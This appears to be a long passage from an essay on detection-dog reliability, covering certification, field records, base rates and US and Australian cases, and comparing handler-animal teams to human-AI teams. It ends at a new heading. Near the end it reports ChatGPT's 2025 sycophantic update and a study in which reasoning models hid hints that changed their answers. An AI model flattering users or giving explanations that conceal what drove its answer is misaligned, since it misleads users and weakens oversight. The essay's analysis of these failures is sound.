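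The handlers may have made the difference. Most kept their dogs on a leash and often sent them back to boxes they had skipped, so few searches were incomplete. The shelter dogs had worked off the leash and could stop searching. The certified dogs or their handlers may also have been used to finding something. In an earlier survey cited by the researchers, 75 per cent of 38 professional handlers said they ran at most one blank search in a training session.

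Practice with fewer targets seems to help. Over three days, the researchers gradually reduced the share of trials with a target from 90 to about 20 per cent for twelve of the dogs and kept it at 90 per cent for the other eleven. When targets were rare again, the first group was right in 92 per cent of trials and the second in 82 per cent. The difference was barely statistically significant and came from fewer false alerts. The final test had too few targets to measure misses well.

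A certification test cannot make targets as rare as they are in an airport, because the team might have to search for weeks before encountering one. Assessors can instead watch how the dog searches at work. In the laboratory, a slow start and skipped ports were the clearest signs that a dog was about to make a mistake.

When real targets are rare, an alert is also less likely to be correct, even if the team performs as well as it did in the test. Suppose the best team in the 56-team trial kept its 88 per cent hit rate and 6 per cent false alert rate while searching bags, and one bag in a thousand contained explosives. Only about one in seventy of its alerts would be correct.

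### What ten hidden samples can show

Even a realistic test with fresh samples leaves room for luck. Suppose a team must search for ten hidden samples and may miss one. If it has the same chance *p* of finding each sample, and one result does not affect another, its chance of passing is

*p*¹⁰ + 10 × *p*⁹ × (1 − *p*).

The first part is the chance of finding all ten. The second is the chance of finding exactly nine, which includes a factor of ten because any of the ten samples could be the one it misses. The table compares this with a test of fifty samples that allows five misses, which keeps the pass mark at 90 per cent.

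| True hit rate | Passes with 10 samples, 1 miss allowed | Passes with 50 samples, 5 misses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15% | under 1% |
| 80% | 38% | 5% |
| 90% | 74% | 62% |
| 95% | 91% | 96% |

The short test passes more than a third of the teams that miss one target in five, and it fails about a quarter of those whose true hit rate is exactly the 90 per cent pass mark. The longer test is much better at rejecting the weaker teams, but it also fails more of the 90 per cent teams, because luck has less effect on a longer test and these teams have no margin above the pass mark.

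The value of a certificate also depends on who takes the test. If half the candidates have a true hit rate of 80 per cent and the other half 95 per cent, about 29 per cent of the teams that pass the short test will come from the weaker half. For a single team that finds nine out of ten targets, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true hit rate runs from about 55 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

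However, bad luck cannot explain the results of the 56-team trial. A team that completed both days had about 22 targets to find in the Standard 092 searches and needed to find 20. A team with a true hit rate of 90 per cent would have had about a 62 per cent chance of finding that many. If all 54 teams had been that good, around thirty should have reached the required hit rate, but none did.

The calculation assumes that each sample is a separate chance to succeed or fail, which is rarely true with dogs. A dog that always finds four kinds of explosive and never recognises a fifth has an average hit rate of 80 per cent across the five, but it does not have the 38 per cent chance of passing that the calculation gives. If the ten samples include two of each kind, the dog will miss two and fail every time. If the assessor cannot obtain the fifth explosive and leaves it out, the dog will pass every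 time with a perfect score.

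## What can field records show about a team's reliability?

A certification test may have only a few hidden samples, while a working team can do hundreds of searches in a year. According to the news site HuffPost, one Illinois State Police dog did 252 sniffs in eleven months of 2007 and 2008. No assessor had set up those searches, and the handler was doing his ordinary job. For judging reliability, such a record has the advantages of size and realistic conditions over a ten-sample test, but many of its results are ambiguous or missing because the right answer is usually unknown in the field.

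### What a good record contains

The AAFS Standards Board's draft on drug dogs requires records of training, assessments, certification and ordinary work. Assessment records must show all four outcomes: targets the team found, targets it missed, false alerts, and blank places where it correctly reported nothing. People often leave out the blank places because nothing happened there, but without them nobody can calculate a false alert rate.

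The record must also state whether the test was single- or double-blind, what trained response the handler described beforehand, the size of the search area, the weather and how long the samples had been in place. It lists the distractors and the type, amount, container and location of each sample, since all these details affect what a score means.

Assessors and trainers also have to write down any faults and what they did about them. A supervisor can then see whether a dog that missed heroin in March had extra practice with it and found it in June. The draft recommends but does not require that a supervisor review the records, and it lets each organisation decide how long to keep them.

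Records of real searches include who asked for the dog, the conditions, the size of the search, the result, any trained response and the date of the team's latest certification. They must be kept apart from the team's other records, because mixing them with training records would produce meaningless averages. Suppose a dog is right in 95 of 100 training alerts, and officers find drugs after 10 of its 40 alerts at work. The combined figure is 75 per cent, which describes neither the dog's training record nor its results at work.

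The draft is less convincing on how to use the results of real searches. Under its rules, a confirmed find may count as evidence of a team's capability, but an unconfirmed alert must not count in judging its proficiency. A team with 40 finds from 50 alerts and a team with 40 finds from 400 would then both be credited with 40 finds. The Board is right that an unconfirmed alert may not be a mistake, but reporting both numbers and explaining the uncertainty would be fairer than counting only the successes. The figures should exist, because handlers must record alerts even when nobody finds drugs, and the Board accepts that these alerts may be relevant in testimony.

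### Unconfirmed alerts and unseen misses

| What happened | In a test | At work |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, target present | Hit | Known if the search finds the target |
| Alert, no target present | False alert | Unconfirmed, because the target may be too well hidden to find |
| No alert, target present | Miss | Usually unknown, because nobody searches |
| No alert, no target present | Correct | Usually unknown, because nobody searches |

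When an alert is unconfirmed, the dog may have made a mistake, the handler may have cued or misread it, the drugs may be in a hidden compartment, or drugs that were in the car earlier may have left an odour behind. According to the Board's definitions, nobody can distinguish an error from lingering odour during real searches. Yet the same draft requires handlers to record "any false positives, and any false negatives" from those searches, which they mostly cannot identify.

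When a dog alerts but a search finds no drugs, the dog may have been responding to lingering odour. In the Chicago Tribune's *Drug-sniffing Dogs In Traffic Stops Often Wrong* (2011), the trainer Alex Rothacker rubbed a bag of marijuana against a block in a wall, and two of his German shepherds alerted to the block with little hesitation. This shows that dogs can respond to residue, but not how many fruitless searches residue explains. Rothacker said residue could not explain all of them and blamed poor training for some.

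Misses are harder to study, because police seldom search a car if the dog doesn't alert. A dog that responds only to the strongest odours could have an excellent record, since nearly all its alerts would lead to drugs and nobody would find the drugs it missed. Logs of people working with AI can have the same gap if nobody rechecks the answers that looked fine.

Mine-clearance inspectors partly fill this gap by searching some of the cleared ground again. Police could do something similar when they already plan to search a place, for example under a warrant. If the dog went first and the handler wrote down the result before the search, the record would include some misses. These places would not be typical, because police already had good reason to suspect them, but this would be better than having no misses on record.

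### How often is an alert right?

A team's positive predictive value falls as targets become rarer, and a formula shows by how much. If *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false alert rate and *b* the share of places that hold a target, then

positive predictive value = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The top of the fraction is the share of all places where the team alerts correctly, and the bottom is the share where it alerts at all. Suppose a team searches 1,000 places with a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false alert rate of 10 per cent, the limits in the draft standard.

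| Places with a target | Correct alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (one in two) | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 50 (one in twenty) | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 10 (one in a hundred) | 9 | 99 | 8% |

If one place in a hundred holds a target, a team that searches 1,000 places has 990 chances to give a false alert and only ten to give a correct one. Even with a low false alert rate, most of the team's alerts can be false.

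This makes it hard to infer a team's ability from its record. If officers find drugs after 44 per cent of a team's alerts, the team could be one that alerts to 90 per cent of cars with drugs and 10 per cent of cars without, where about 8 per cent of the cars it searches hold drugs. It could also be a far worse team that alerts to 60 per cent of cars with drugs and 40 per cent of cars without, where about 34 per cent hold drugs. (Both calculations ignore lingering odour.)

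### Aldo and the Supreme Court

In June 2006 William Wheetley, a police dog handler in Florida, stopped Clayton Harris's truck because its licence plate had expired. Harris was shaking and breathing fast, and he had an open can of beer. When he refused to let Wheetley search the truck, Wheetley walked his dog Aldo around it, and Aldo alerted at the driver's door handle. Wheetley found none of the five drugs that Aldo was trained to detect, but he found 200 loose pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again. Aldo alerted at the same handle, but this time Wheetley searched the truck and found nothing of interest.

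Harris asked the court to exclude the evidence from the first search. Such a search requires "probable cause", which in American law means roughly a fair probability of finding contraband or evidence of a crime. The court had to decide whether Aldo's alert provided it.

According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Florida v. Harris* (2013), reproduced on FindLaw, Aldo completed a 120-hour course with a different handler in 2004 and received a one-year certification from a private company. He and Wheetley became a team in 2005 and took a 40-hour refresher course together. The certification had lapsed by the time of the first stop. Florida did not require certification, but under the AAFS Standards Board's draft, Aldo's would not have covered him and Wheetley as a team even before it lapsed.

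Wheetley and Aldo also trained for four hours a week. Their monthly logs showed that Aldo always found the hidden drugs and performed "satisfactorily", the higher of two grades, on every training day. Wheetley kept records of real searches only when an alert led to an arrest. He attributed the two alerts at Harris's door handle to methamphetamine odour from Harris's hand.

The Florida Supreme Court ruled for Harris. It held that training and certification were not enough, and that the state must also produce records of the dog's work, including alerts after which officers found nothing. Such records might reveal that a handler was cueing the dog or that the dog could not tell lingering odour from actual drugs. Under the ruling, an officer who did not keep them could never have probable cause based on the dog's alert.

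The United States Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision. Justice Elena Kagan objected to the fixed checklist because judges are supposed to weigh all the circumstances and let strong evidence on one point make up for a gap on another. She asked how a new dog with no field record could ever pass. She also thought controlled tests were better evidence than field records, the opposite of the Florida judges' view. Field records omit most misses, and they may count an alert as false when the dog correctly smelled hidden drugs or lingering odour. In a controlled test, the designers know where the drugs are, so they can tell when the dog is right.

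A court may therefore presume that an alert provides probable cause if a genuine organisation has certified the dog in a controlled setting, or if the dog has recently completed a training programme that tested the dog. The defendant can challenge this presumption by questioning the officer or calling an expert, and can argue that the test was too lax, the handler cued the dog or the conditions were unfamiliar. Records of real searches "may sometimes be relevant", but the state does not have to produce them.

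Kagan was right about the gaps in these records. But how many of the cars that police stop contain drugs matters just as much here, and a controlled test leaves that out. An assessor decides how many samples to hide, so the test can measure a hit rate and a false alert rate but cannot show how often an alert on the road leads to drugs. That is close to what a judge has to decide, and the record of real searches measures it directly, if crudely. Lingering odour is less of an excuse for this purpose, because the officer who searches the car finds nothing even when the dog has correctly smelled yesterday's marijuana.

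Kagan answered that a well-trained dog's alert makes it fairly probable that officers will find drugs or other evidence of a drug crime, such as Harris's ingredients. This may often be true, but only results from real searches could confirm it. She also wrote that courts should not judge probable cause by what one search happened to find. That is a good reason to give little weight to Aldo's two alerts at Harris's truck, but it is not a reason to ignore the results of a hundred earlier alerts.

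The tests in this case were also weak. Wheetley said he hid the drugs for the weekly exercises himself, so he knew where they were in at least those tests. His log had only two grades, so it gives little information about false alerts. Harris's lawyers raised the lack of blind testing only when the case reached the Supreme Court, which was too late. The Court's preference for controlled tests over street records is reasonable if the tests are blind, but here it favoured a log that a handler could fill with perfect scores without learning whether he was cueing his dog.

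### The dog that nearly always alerted

Two years later, a federal appeals court applied this ruling to a dog with a worse record. In October 2010, police in Bloomington, Illinois, stopped Larry Bentley for a lane violation and called for a drug dog named Lex. Lex alerted, and the officers found nearly 15 kilograms of cocaine. Chief Judge Wood (2015), in *United States of America v. Larry Bentley*, reported that Lex alerted in 93 per cent of his vehicle sniffs and that his handler found drugs after 59.5 per cent of those alerts.

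Together, these two figures imply that out of 100 cars, Lex would alert at 93, and officers would find drugs in about 55 of those. That leaves 38 cars where he alerted and they found nothing, and seven where he did not alert. Even if all seven were empty, he alerted at 38 of the 45 cars in which nobody found drugs, or 84 per cent. His false alert rate could be as low as 10 per cent only if hidden drugs or lingering odour explained all 38 alerts. A single error would make the rate at least one in eight, counting that car and the seven where he did not alert.

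Lex's alerts also gave the officers very little information. At least 55 per cent of all the cars he sniffed contained drugs. After an alert the figure was 59.5 per cent, so an alert raised the chance of a find by four or five percentage points at most. Nearly all the useful information came from whatever had made the police call for the dog.

The founder of the institute that trained Lex said he did not like to see such a high alert rate, but that Bloomington's police used Lex only when they already suspected drugs. That explains why so many of the cars contained drugs. It may also explain some of the alerts to cars without drugs, because people the police suspect may have used or carried drugs recently, but it is hard to believe that it explains all 38.

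Lex's handler also testified that he rewarded every alert in the field with a rubber hose stuffed with a sock. Wood wrote that this "seems like a terrible way to promote accurate detection", since a dog that wants the hose should alert every time. In 2012, long after Bentley's arrest, Lex failed two simulated vehicle searches and then spent two weeks off duty.

Bentley still lost, because the trial judge had heard experts from both sides and believed the government's, and Wood saw no reason to overrule him. She added that a find rate of 59.5 per cent was good enough even if she set the Supreme Court's ruling aside. In 2014, two other federal appeals courts had accepted lower rates, 57 per cent in *United States v. Holleman* and 43 per cent in *United States v. Green*. Wood warned against "a race to the bottom" and said that courts might exclude evidence if police did not improve their dogs'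 training.

These courts looked mainly at how often an alert led to drugs. They could also have asked how often officers would have found drugs by searching the same cars without an alert. A rate of 43 per cent is useful evidence if only 5 per cent of the cars contain drugs, but a rate of 59.5 per cent is almost worthless if 55 per cent do.

### Traffic stops in Illinois

The Chicago Tribune analysed traffic-stop data from 2007 to 2009 that Illinois collected to study racial profiling. Officers found drugs or drug paraphernalia after 44 per cent of the dogs' alerts, and after 27 per cent of alerts when the driver was Hispanic.

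The data had serious gaps. The state gave police no guidance on what counted as an alert, and neither the Chicago police nor the state police reported any. That left only suburban departments, and only six of them averaged at least ten alerts a year. The form also had no place to record signs of lingering odour, a complaint reported in Illinois Times. One handler told the Chicago Tribune about a driver who reeked of marijuana and had a stem stuck to his shirt, but had no drugs in the car. In the data, an alert like that would look the same as a dog's mistake.

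The lower figure for Hispanic drivers might arise because handlers who suspected them cued their dogs or read too much into the dogs' behaviour. It could also arise without any handling error if officers called for a dog on weaker grounds when the driver was Hispanic. Fewer of those cars would contain drugs, so the same dog would be wrong in a larger share of its alerts. For example, a team that alerts to 90 per cent of cars with drugs and 10 per cent of cars without them would be right in 44 per cent of its alerts if 8 per cent of the cars contained drugs, but in 27 per cent if 4 per cent did. Either explanation would be bad for the drivers, but better handling would help only with the first.

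Single departments recorded very few searches involving Hispanic drivers. In McHenry County, officers found drugs or paraphernalia in 32 per cent of 103 searches, but in only one of the eight involving Hispanic drivers. If the true rate were 32 per cent for everyone, eight searches would still produce one find or none about 22 per cent of the time. In Naperville, the rate was one in twelve for Hispanic drivers and 47 per cent overall. Chance is a much less likely explanation there, because a result that low would occur less than 1 per cent of the time if the true rate were 47 per cent for everyone.

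The state police dog in HuffPost's report had a worse record than the suburban average, though HuffPost counted only measurable quantities of drugs. Officers found such quantities after about 35 of the dog's 136 alerts (25.7 per cent). The dog did not alert in the other 116 sniffs. By the same reasoning as for Lex, for its false alert rate to be 10 per cent or less, at most 12 of the 101 unconfirmed alerts could have been mistakes. Police may well be right that residue explains some of the unconfirmed alerts, but for a rate that low it would have to explain nearly nine in ten. This calculation is possible only because the unit recorded the sniffs that produced no alert.

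### Trains and festivals in New South Wales

In New South Wales, Australia, police use drug dogs to screen crowds at railway stations, bars and music festivals. A 2001 law required the state's ombudsman, an independent official who investigates public bodies, to review the practice for two years. The NSW Ombudsman's *Review of the Police Powers (Drug Detection Dogs) Act 2001* (2006) drew on police records, court documents and observation of the dogs at work. Seventeen dogs alerted 10,211 times. Police searched almost everyone a dog alerted to and found drugs in 26 per cent of the searches.

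Nobody had recorded how many people the dogs screened, so their false alert rate can't be calculated. The Ombudsman's observers saw large numbers of people pass without an indication, so these dogs were not alerting at nearly everyone, unlike Lex, who alerted at nearly every car. But with so many people passing, even a low false alert rate could produce thousands of searches that found nothing.

Results varied with the setting. Police found drugs after 39 per cent of indications at dance parties but only 23 per cent in licensed premises such as bars. At a two-day operation around the Big Day Out concerts in 2004, they searched 414 people and charged or cautioned 225 of them (54 per cent) over drugs. If more people at the concerts were carrying drugs, that could explain the higher rate even if the dogs were no more accurate there.

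Individual dogs' find rates ranged from 7 to 56 per cent, a wider spread than the rates for different types of place. This suggests that some dogs were better than others, but a fair comparison would need dogs that worked at the same events and enough indications from each to rule out luck.

The police claimed an accuracy of 70 per cent by also counting people who had no drugs on them but admitted earlier contact with drugs. The Ombudsman rejected this figure as a measure of accuracy. Some of those people had only been near someone smoking cannabis, though the police said their dogs were not trained to respond to cannabis smoke. Others admitted using drugs weeks, months or even years earlier, but the searches were meant to find people who were carrying drugs at the time.

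The 70 per cent figure also lacks a comparison group. Many people at a music festival have been near cannabis smoke, including many whom the dogs ignored. If 60 per cent of the people the dogs ignored would have admitted this too, the admissions are weak evidence that the dogs were accurate. Police officers regularly told people that smoke was the likely cause of an indication, which may have encouraged them to agree. Asking the same questions of some people the dogs had ignored would have shown how much more common admissions were among those the dogs indicated.

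AAP's *false drug dog signs driving obscenely high searches*, a news agency report, covers more than 94,000 searches after dog detections between 2013 and June 2023. Police found no illicit drugs in nearly 71,000 of them, so the find rate was about 25 per cent, almost the same as two decades earlier.

Redfern Legal Centre (2025), a community legal service in Sydney, looked only at strip searches over ten years. Police found drugs in 40.4 per cent of the 6,716 that followed a dog's indication. For the other 75,755, the rate works out at about 11 per cent. The dogs may therefore have added useful information, but some of the difference could come from what people said or did between the indication and the decision to strip-search them. Either way, police strip-searched about 4,000 people after an indication and found no drugs on them.

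The Ombudsman, supported by a senior barrister's advice, concluded that an indication alone was not enough for an officer to reasonably suspect someone of carrying drugs. The American courts that accepted Lex and similar dogs were considering dogs with find rates of 43 to 60 per cent, so the two positions do not necessarily conflict. But the Ombudsman wanted police to train dogs to ignore lingering odour as far as possible, while Kagan wrote that a well-trained dog should alert to it. The Ombudsman's approach makes more sense if the aim is to find people who are carrying drugs now, though it may be hard to teach a dog to distinguish a trace of a drug from a small amount of it.

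### Who gains from an alert?

For an officer who already wants to search a car, even a wrong alert is useful because it provides the legal grounds. The officer makes an arrest if the search finds drugs, but if it finds nothing, the driver usually goes home, and, as the Chicago Tribune points out, no judge reviews the stop. The law firm Brown White's *Challenging the Reliability of Drug-Dog Alerts After Florida v. Harris?* argues that courts encourage this by accepting records that leave out the failures. It compares Wheetley's records to those of a baseball pitcher who negotiates a contract using statistics from only the games he won.

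This could affect a handler's judgement. Suppose a find is worth ten times as much to the officer as avoiding the time and trouble of a fruitless search. He then benefits on average from calling an alert whenever the chance of finding drugs is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. Even an honest handler might call an alert when the dog merely hesitates. The driver bears most of the burden. In the Illinois data, a stop with a fruitless search lasted nearly half an hour on average, and one lasted three hours.

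Kagan took the opposite view in *Florida v. Harris*. She wrote that police forces have a strong incentive to use accurate dogs, because inaccurate ones expose officers to unnecessary risks and waste their time. Handlers add that many apparently false alerts are correct responses to residue, so a low find rate does not show that anyone is misusing the dog.

Kagan's argument works better for explosives than for drugs. A false alert from a bomb dog can empty an airport terminal, which is expensive and embarrassing, and a miss can kill the handler. A drug dog's false alert takes up perhaps half an hour of its department's time, and its misses have almost no consequences for the department because nobody learns of them. Wanting to find drugs does little to discourage false alerts, because a dog that alerts at nearly every suspicious car, as Lex did, will find most of the drugs there.

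Brown White goes further and claims that officers train their dogs to alert as often as possible. The evidence for this is thin. Lex received a reward for every alert and alerted nearly every time, which fits the theory, but there are no figures for how often he alerted before his handler adopted this policy. Handlers also cannot tell during a search whether an alert deserves a reward. If they reward only alerts that lead to drugs, they discourage correct responses to odour from drugs that nobody finds. They can avoid this problem by not rewarding unconfirmed alerts at work and hiding known samples for the dog to find instead, as NPSA recommends for explosives dogs.

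Police departments could also discourage careless alerts by recording every sniff, whether or not the dog alerted, with the reason for calling the dog and the result of any search. A supervisor could then compare teams that do the same kind of work and test the unusual ones double-blind. A low find rate might have an innocent explanation, such as a posting where few people carry drugs. But a team that alerts at 93 per cent of cars on the road should have to show that it can check a car with no drugs in it without alerting.

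## How far does the comparison between working animals and AI hold?

Police also use software to identify suspects. In *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Michael Rich examines programs that use government data to learn who is likely to be committing crimes. Normally an officer decides whether the known facts amount to reasonable suspicion or probable cause, but these programs make that inference instead. Rich likens the programs to drug dogs. In both cases, the officer acts on a signal without being able to tell what produced it.

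Rich finds existing legal doctrine inadequate for such programs and proposes non-judicial ways of ensuring their accuracy. The dog cases suggest what could go wrong if judges simply extended the rule in *Florida v. Harris*. A program, like a dog, could do well in a controlled test and still be wrong about most of the people it flagged, but it would flag far more people. A police dog may do a few hundred sniffs a year, whereas a program could screen a city of a million people overnight. If 1,000 of those people were offenders, and the program flagged 90 per cent of the offenders and 1 per cent of everyone else, about eleven in twelve of the people it flagged would be innocent.

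### Why robot researchers turned to dogs and horses

Most research comparing animals with machines is about robots. *Human-Animal Trust as an Analog for Human-Robot Trust* (Billings, Schaefer and colleagues, 2012), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, reviewed research on people's trust in animals in order to understand trust in robots. Few people had studied trust in robots, and experiments with live robots were expensive. The first search found 166 articles, but most were irrelevant, and the final review covered 21 articles and a book chapter.

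Billings and colleagues identified ten factors that affect trust in an animal, including its predictability, its performance, the person's earlier experience with animals and the risk involved. Most of the ten had also appeared in their earlier work on robots. They concluded that several aspects of trust in animals are good analogs for trust in robots, though they admitted that much of the evidence was theoretical or anecdotal. Most of their sources dealt with pets or horse riding and mentioned trust only in passing. The factors are also so general that a review of trust in surgeons or cars might produce a similar list. The overlap doesn't show that a method for training dog handlers would work for robot operators.

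Military researchers had the more practical aim of turning robots into teammates that needed little supervision. Phillips, Ososky and colleagues proposed animal teams as a guide to designing the robots and training their human teammates in *Human-Animal Teams As An Analog For Future Human-Robot Teams* (2012). Ososky, Schuster and colleagues argued in *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams* that designers should calibrate trust in a robot, not simply increase it. In 2016, Kapalo, Phillips and Fiore were still suggesting ways to test the comparison empirically in *The Application And Extension Of The Human-Animal Team Model*.

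Lum (2023), in *Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming*, gives two reasons for using animals rather than human colleagues as the model. First, people have much more experience with animals than with robots, so they are better at recognising an animal's limits and less likely to be frustrated by them. Second, neither animals nor robots can tell their human partners things in ordinary language. The first reason may still hold, but the second does not apply to a language model, which communicates almost entirely in ordinary language.

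*Birds of a Different Feather Flock Together* (Cohen, Grimm and colleagues, 2025) considers teams that include an animal, a person and a machine. For example, when a guide dog stops, a camera with image-recognition software could tell the dog's owner whether the obstacle is a wall or a stair. The dog and the software would do different jobs, and the owner would have to learn when to rely on each.

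### Wood's case for handlers

The philosopher Nathan Wood (not the judge who ruled on Lex) develops the comparison furthest, in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026). Wood, who writes mainly about military AI, argues that people who operate opaque and partly unpredictable systems should think of themselves as handlers, not users.

Wood first argues that trust does not require transparency. Following the researchers Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, he divides trust into judgements of whether an agent is capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. Suppose an opaque targeting system works in every test, under many conditions, and never strikes when doing so would endanger many civilians. An officer could reasonably judge it capable, reliable and in some sense ethical without understanding how it works. He adds that we trust other people without seeing into their minds.

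Wood wants familiarity instead of transparency. Dog owners often notice something is wrong with their dog before they can say what it is, and tank commanders may have the same experience with a tank. Wood thinks someone who has worked closely with an AI system can develop a similar feel for when it is likely to fail, and in combat there may be no time for any other check.

If familiarity matters this much, handlers need to take part while developers are still training the system, as Wood recommends. They should learn what data it is trained on, watch it make mistakes, see how the developers correct them, and try to trick or "break" it themselves. Wood compares buying a finished system to buying a trained dog and expecting it to obey a stranger. After a failure in the field, handlers should help find the fault and have a say in any retraining.

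Handlers are also responsible for what the system does. A combat dog's handler decides when to take off the muzzle and answers for what follows. Wood argues that an AI handler must likewise call off a strike that would put too many civilians at risk, and is to blame for a bad decision to go ahead. This is meant to close the "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody is answerable for the actions of an autonomous machine.

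### Where Wood himself sees differences

Wood accepts that dogs are only a starting point. A dog's mistake affects one search, but many weapons may run the same AI and fail together. This makes it harder to borrow from dog programmes, which approve teams one at a time and have no procedure for a fault that hundreds of certified teams share.

Dogs and AI systems also make mistakes for different reasons. A dog may be frightened or overexcited, while an AI system may fail because of a programming error, bad training data or an enemy's electronic interference. This makes it harder to apply handlers' methods to AI, because a handler can see that a dog is panting, but an AI system may give no outward sign that its input is unlike anything in its training.

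Wood also worries about handlers becoming attached to machines. He cites a soldier who ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot, which defeats the purpose of sending a robot. He suggests pairing the handler with the software and treating the machine that carries it as replaceable. Attachment makes certification no harder than it already is with dogs, since dog programmes also need outside assessors to judge handlers who are fond of their animals.

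The last difference is sincerity. Wood thinks a dog can show sincerity towards its handler, whereas a machine's friendly signals could weaken trust because they may seem to be mere programming. Sincerity matters little for certification, because an assessor counts finds and false alerts whether or not the dog is sincere.

### Can a handler feel a failure coming?

Wood is right that trust does not require transparency. In his own example, the officer has good reason to trust the targeting system because it passed many varied tests, not because anyone is familiar with it. Yet Wood concludes that trust should rest on an intimate sense of a system's reliability rather than academic knowledge of it. He does not say what a handler should do when this sense and the test results disagree.

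The evidence from animals gives reason to be careful about relying on familiarity. In the study of trainee search-dog handlers, their rankings of their own dogs' distraction and overall ability agreed poorly with those of independent raters. Billings and colleagues cite the killer whale Tilikum, which killed its trainer in 2010, as a reminder that even daily contact with an animal does not make its behaviour fully predictable. Wood concedes in a footnote that trust based on familiarity may not translate directly into an ability to predict behaviour, and that a handler also needs some technical knowledge.

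A case from April 2025 is more favourable to him. OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT's answers flattering and much too agreeable, and withdrew it within days. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it released the update after standard evaluations and a small trial with users had looked good, even though some expert testers, who knew the model well, had felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

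But this case is well known partly because the testers were right. To find out how reliable such feelings are, someone would also have to count how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine.

An evaluator could test a handler's feel for a system by asking the handler to predict which tasks it will fail. Suppose the handler marks 20 of 100 tasks as risky, and the system then fails 12 of the 100. If ten of those failures are among the marked tasks, the handler's feel for the system is very useful. If only two are, then however confident the handler felt, their predictions were no better than chance.

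Familiarity is also unlikely to improve judgement without feedback. When a trainee dog handler walks past the right locker, the trainer points out the mistake. Someone who uses AI to summarise documents and never checks the summaries may get used to the system without learning where it goes wrong.

### Users who never saw the training

A military unit that commissions its own system might be able to involve its operators in the training. A doctor or clerk who uses a commercial model can rarely take part in its training. The developer trained it before they used it, on data the user cannot examine and for many purposes besides the user's own.

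Wood's requirement is too strict even for dogs, because guide-dog owners usually miss their dogs' early training. Users of commercial models are in much the same position, except that they usually have no instructor to practise with afterwards. They can still do part of what Wood asks by practising on cases with known answers and deliberately looking for tasks at which the model fails, and this part of handler training is fairly easy to borrow.

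The comparison is harder to apply to responsibility. Wood says that handlers should have a say in retraining because they will answer for mistakes. By the same reasoning, a clerk who has no say in how a company trains its model should not have to answer for all of that model's mistakes. The clerk may be to blame for accepting an answer without an obvious check, but not for a fault that no reasonable check would have found.

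*Why robots should not be treated like animals* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2018) argues that comparisons with animals are misleading about legal liability and about the moral status of humanlike robots. According to the University of Bergen's summary of the article, the main reason is that animals suffer and robots do not. That difference matters for how people should treat a robot, but a blank search is a good test whether or not the searcher can suffer. Liability matters more for certification, because the manufacturer of a commercial model can keep altering it after the customer starts using it. A certificate that named only the user and the model would leave out a party with a lot of control over the result.

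### Millions of users, identical copies

A detection dog usually works with one handler, while millions of people may use the same AI model. Testing every pair of person and model would be impossible, so a certifying body would have to limit testing to jobs in which mistakes are serious.

An AI model can be copied exactly, so someone who has passed a test with one copy should not need another test to use an identical one, as long as its settings and the task are the same. In this respect, an AI model is more like an airport X-ray machine than a detection dog. Cohen and colleagues point out that dog handlers in airport security often work only with particular dogs, whereas X-ray operators typically rotate between machines of a kind they are trained to use.

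Evaluators can also test a model on far more cases than a dog could work through. Ten hidden samples leave a dog team's true hit rate very uncertain, but if a model gets 90 per cent of 10,000 independent cases right, the margin of error is only about 0.6 percentage points either way. The model does not tire, and evaluators can start each case afresh so that earlier ones have no influence. A test of the model together with the person who works with it cannot be nearly as long, because the person gets tired and remembers earlier cases.

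Copies also help separate the person's contribution from the model's. The experiment that gave nine dogs a second handler was too small for this, but an evaluator could give a hundred people the same version of a model and the same cases. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so each person would need enough cases for this variation to average out. Any large differences that remained would come from how the people used the model.

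An identical copy of an AI model is a poor check on the original. A second dog may find some of the mines the first one missed, but if two copies of a model always fail on the same cases, the second will catch nothing the first missed.

*Reimagining Trustworthy Robot Fleets with Animal Analogies* describes how people stop working with a whole group of robots when one proves less reliable than the rest. This would usually be an overreaction with a kennel of dogs, because one dog's fault is weak evidence of faults in the others, but it may be sensible with copies of a single AI model, since they probably all have the same fault.

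### Updates

A dog's performance can drift, but its handler is still working with the same dog. An AI company can replace a model for all its users in a day, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Users' experience with the old version may then mislead them, and a certificate based on that version may no longer apply to any model in use. This is one of the most serious obstacles to borrowing the one-year certificate from dog programmes, and any joint certificate would need rules about when an update requires a new test.

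An AI company can keep an old version of a model running unchanged or bring it back after a bad update, as OpenAI did, but a trainer cannot return a dog to an earlier condition. If the supplier agrees to keep the version fixed and announce changes, a certificate for a person and a model could describe the model more exactly than a dog certificate describes the dog. Without such an agreement, the user might not know that the model had changed.

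### Explanations that sound right

Unlike a dog, which freezes and leaves the handler to work out why, a language model can give a reason for its answer, but that reason may not be what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, it did so 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

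In the other cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have known that the hint mattered. It is as if Hans had taken his answer from the questioner's head movements and then explained how he did the sum. Both models date from early 2025 and newer ones may do better, but users still can't assume that a plausible explanation is true.

Wood discusses this problem in general terms. An explanation can help a handler who already knows the system, but it can also create a false sense of security and make the handler less suspicious. When a system gives no explanation, it is at least clear that the human has to judge.

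On balance, fluent explanations make it harder to apply lessons from handler-animal teams to AI. A dog handler learns to read one animal's behaviour, but an AI user has to judge both an answer and the argument for it, and the argument may be most persuasive when the answer is wrong. A test of the user and model together would therefore need some cases in which the model defends a bad answer persuasively. Unlike a dog's freeze, though, an explanation may mention facts or sources that the user can check.

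### Looking inside

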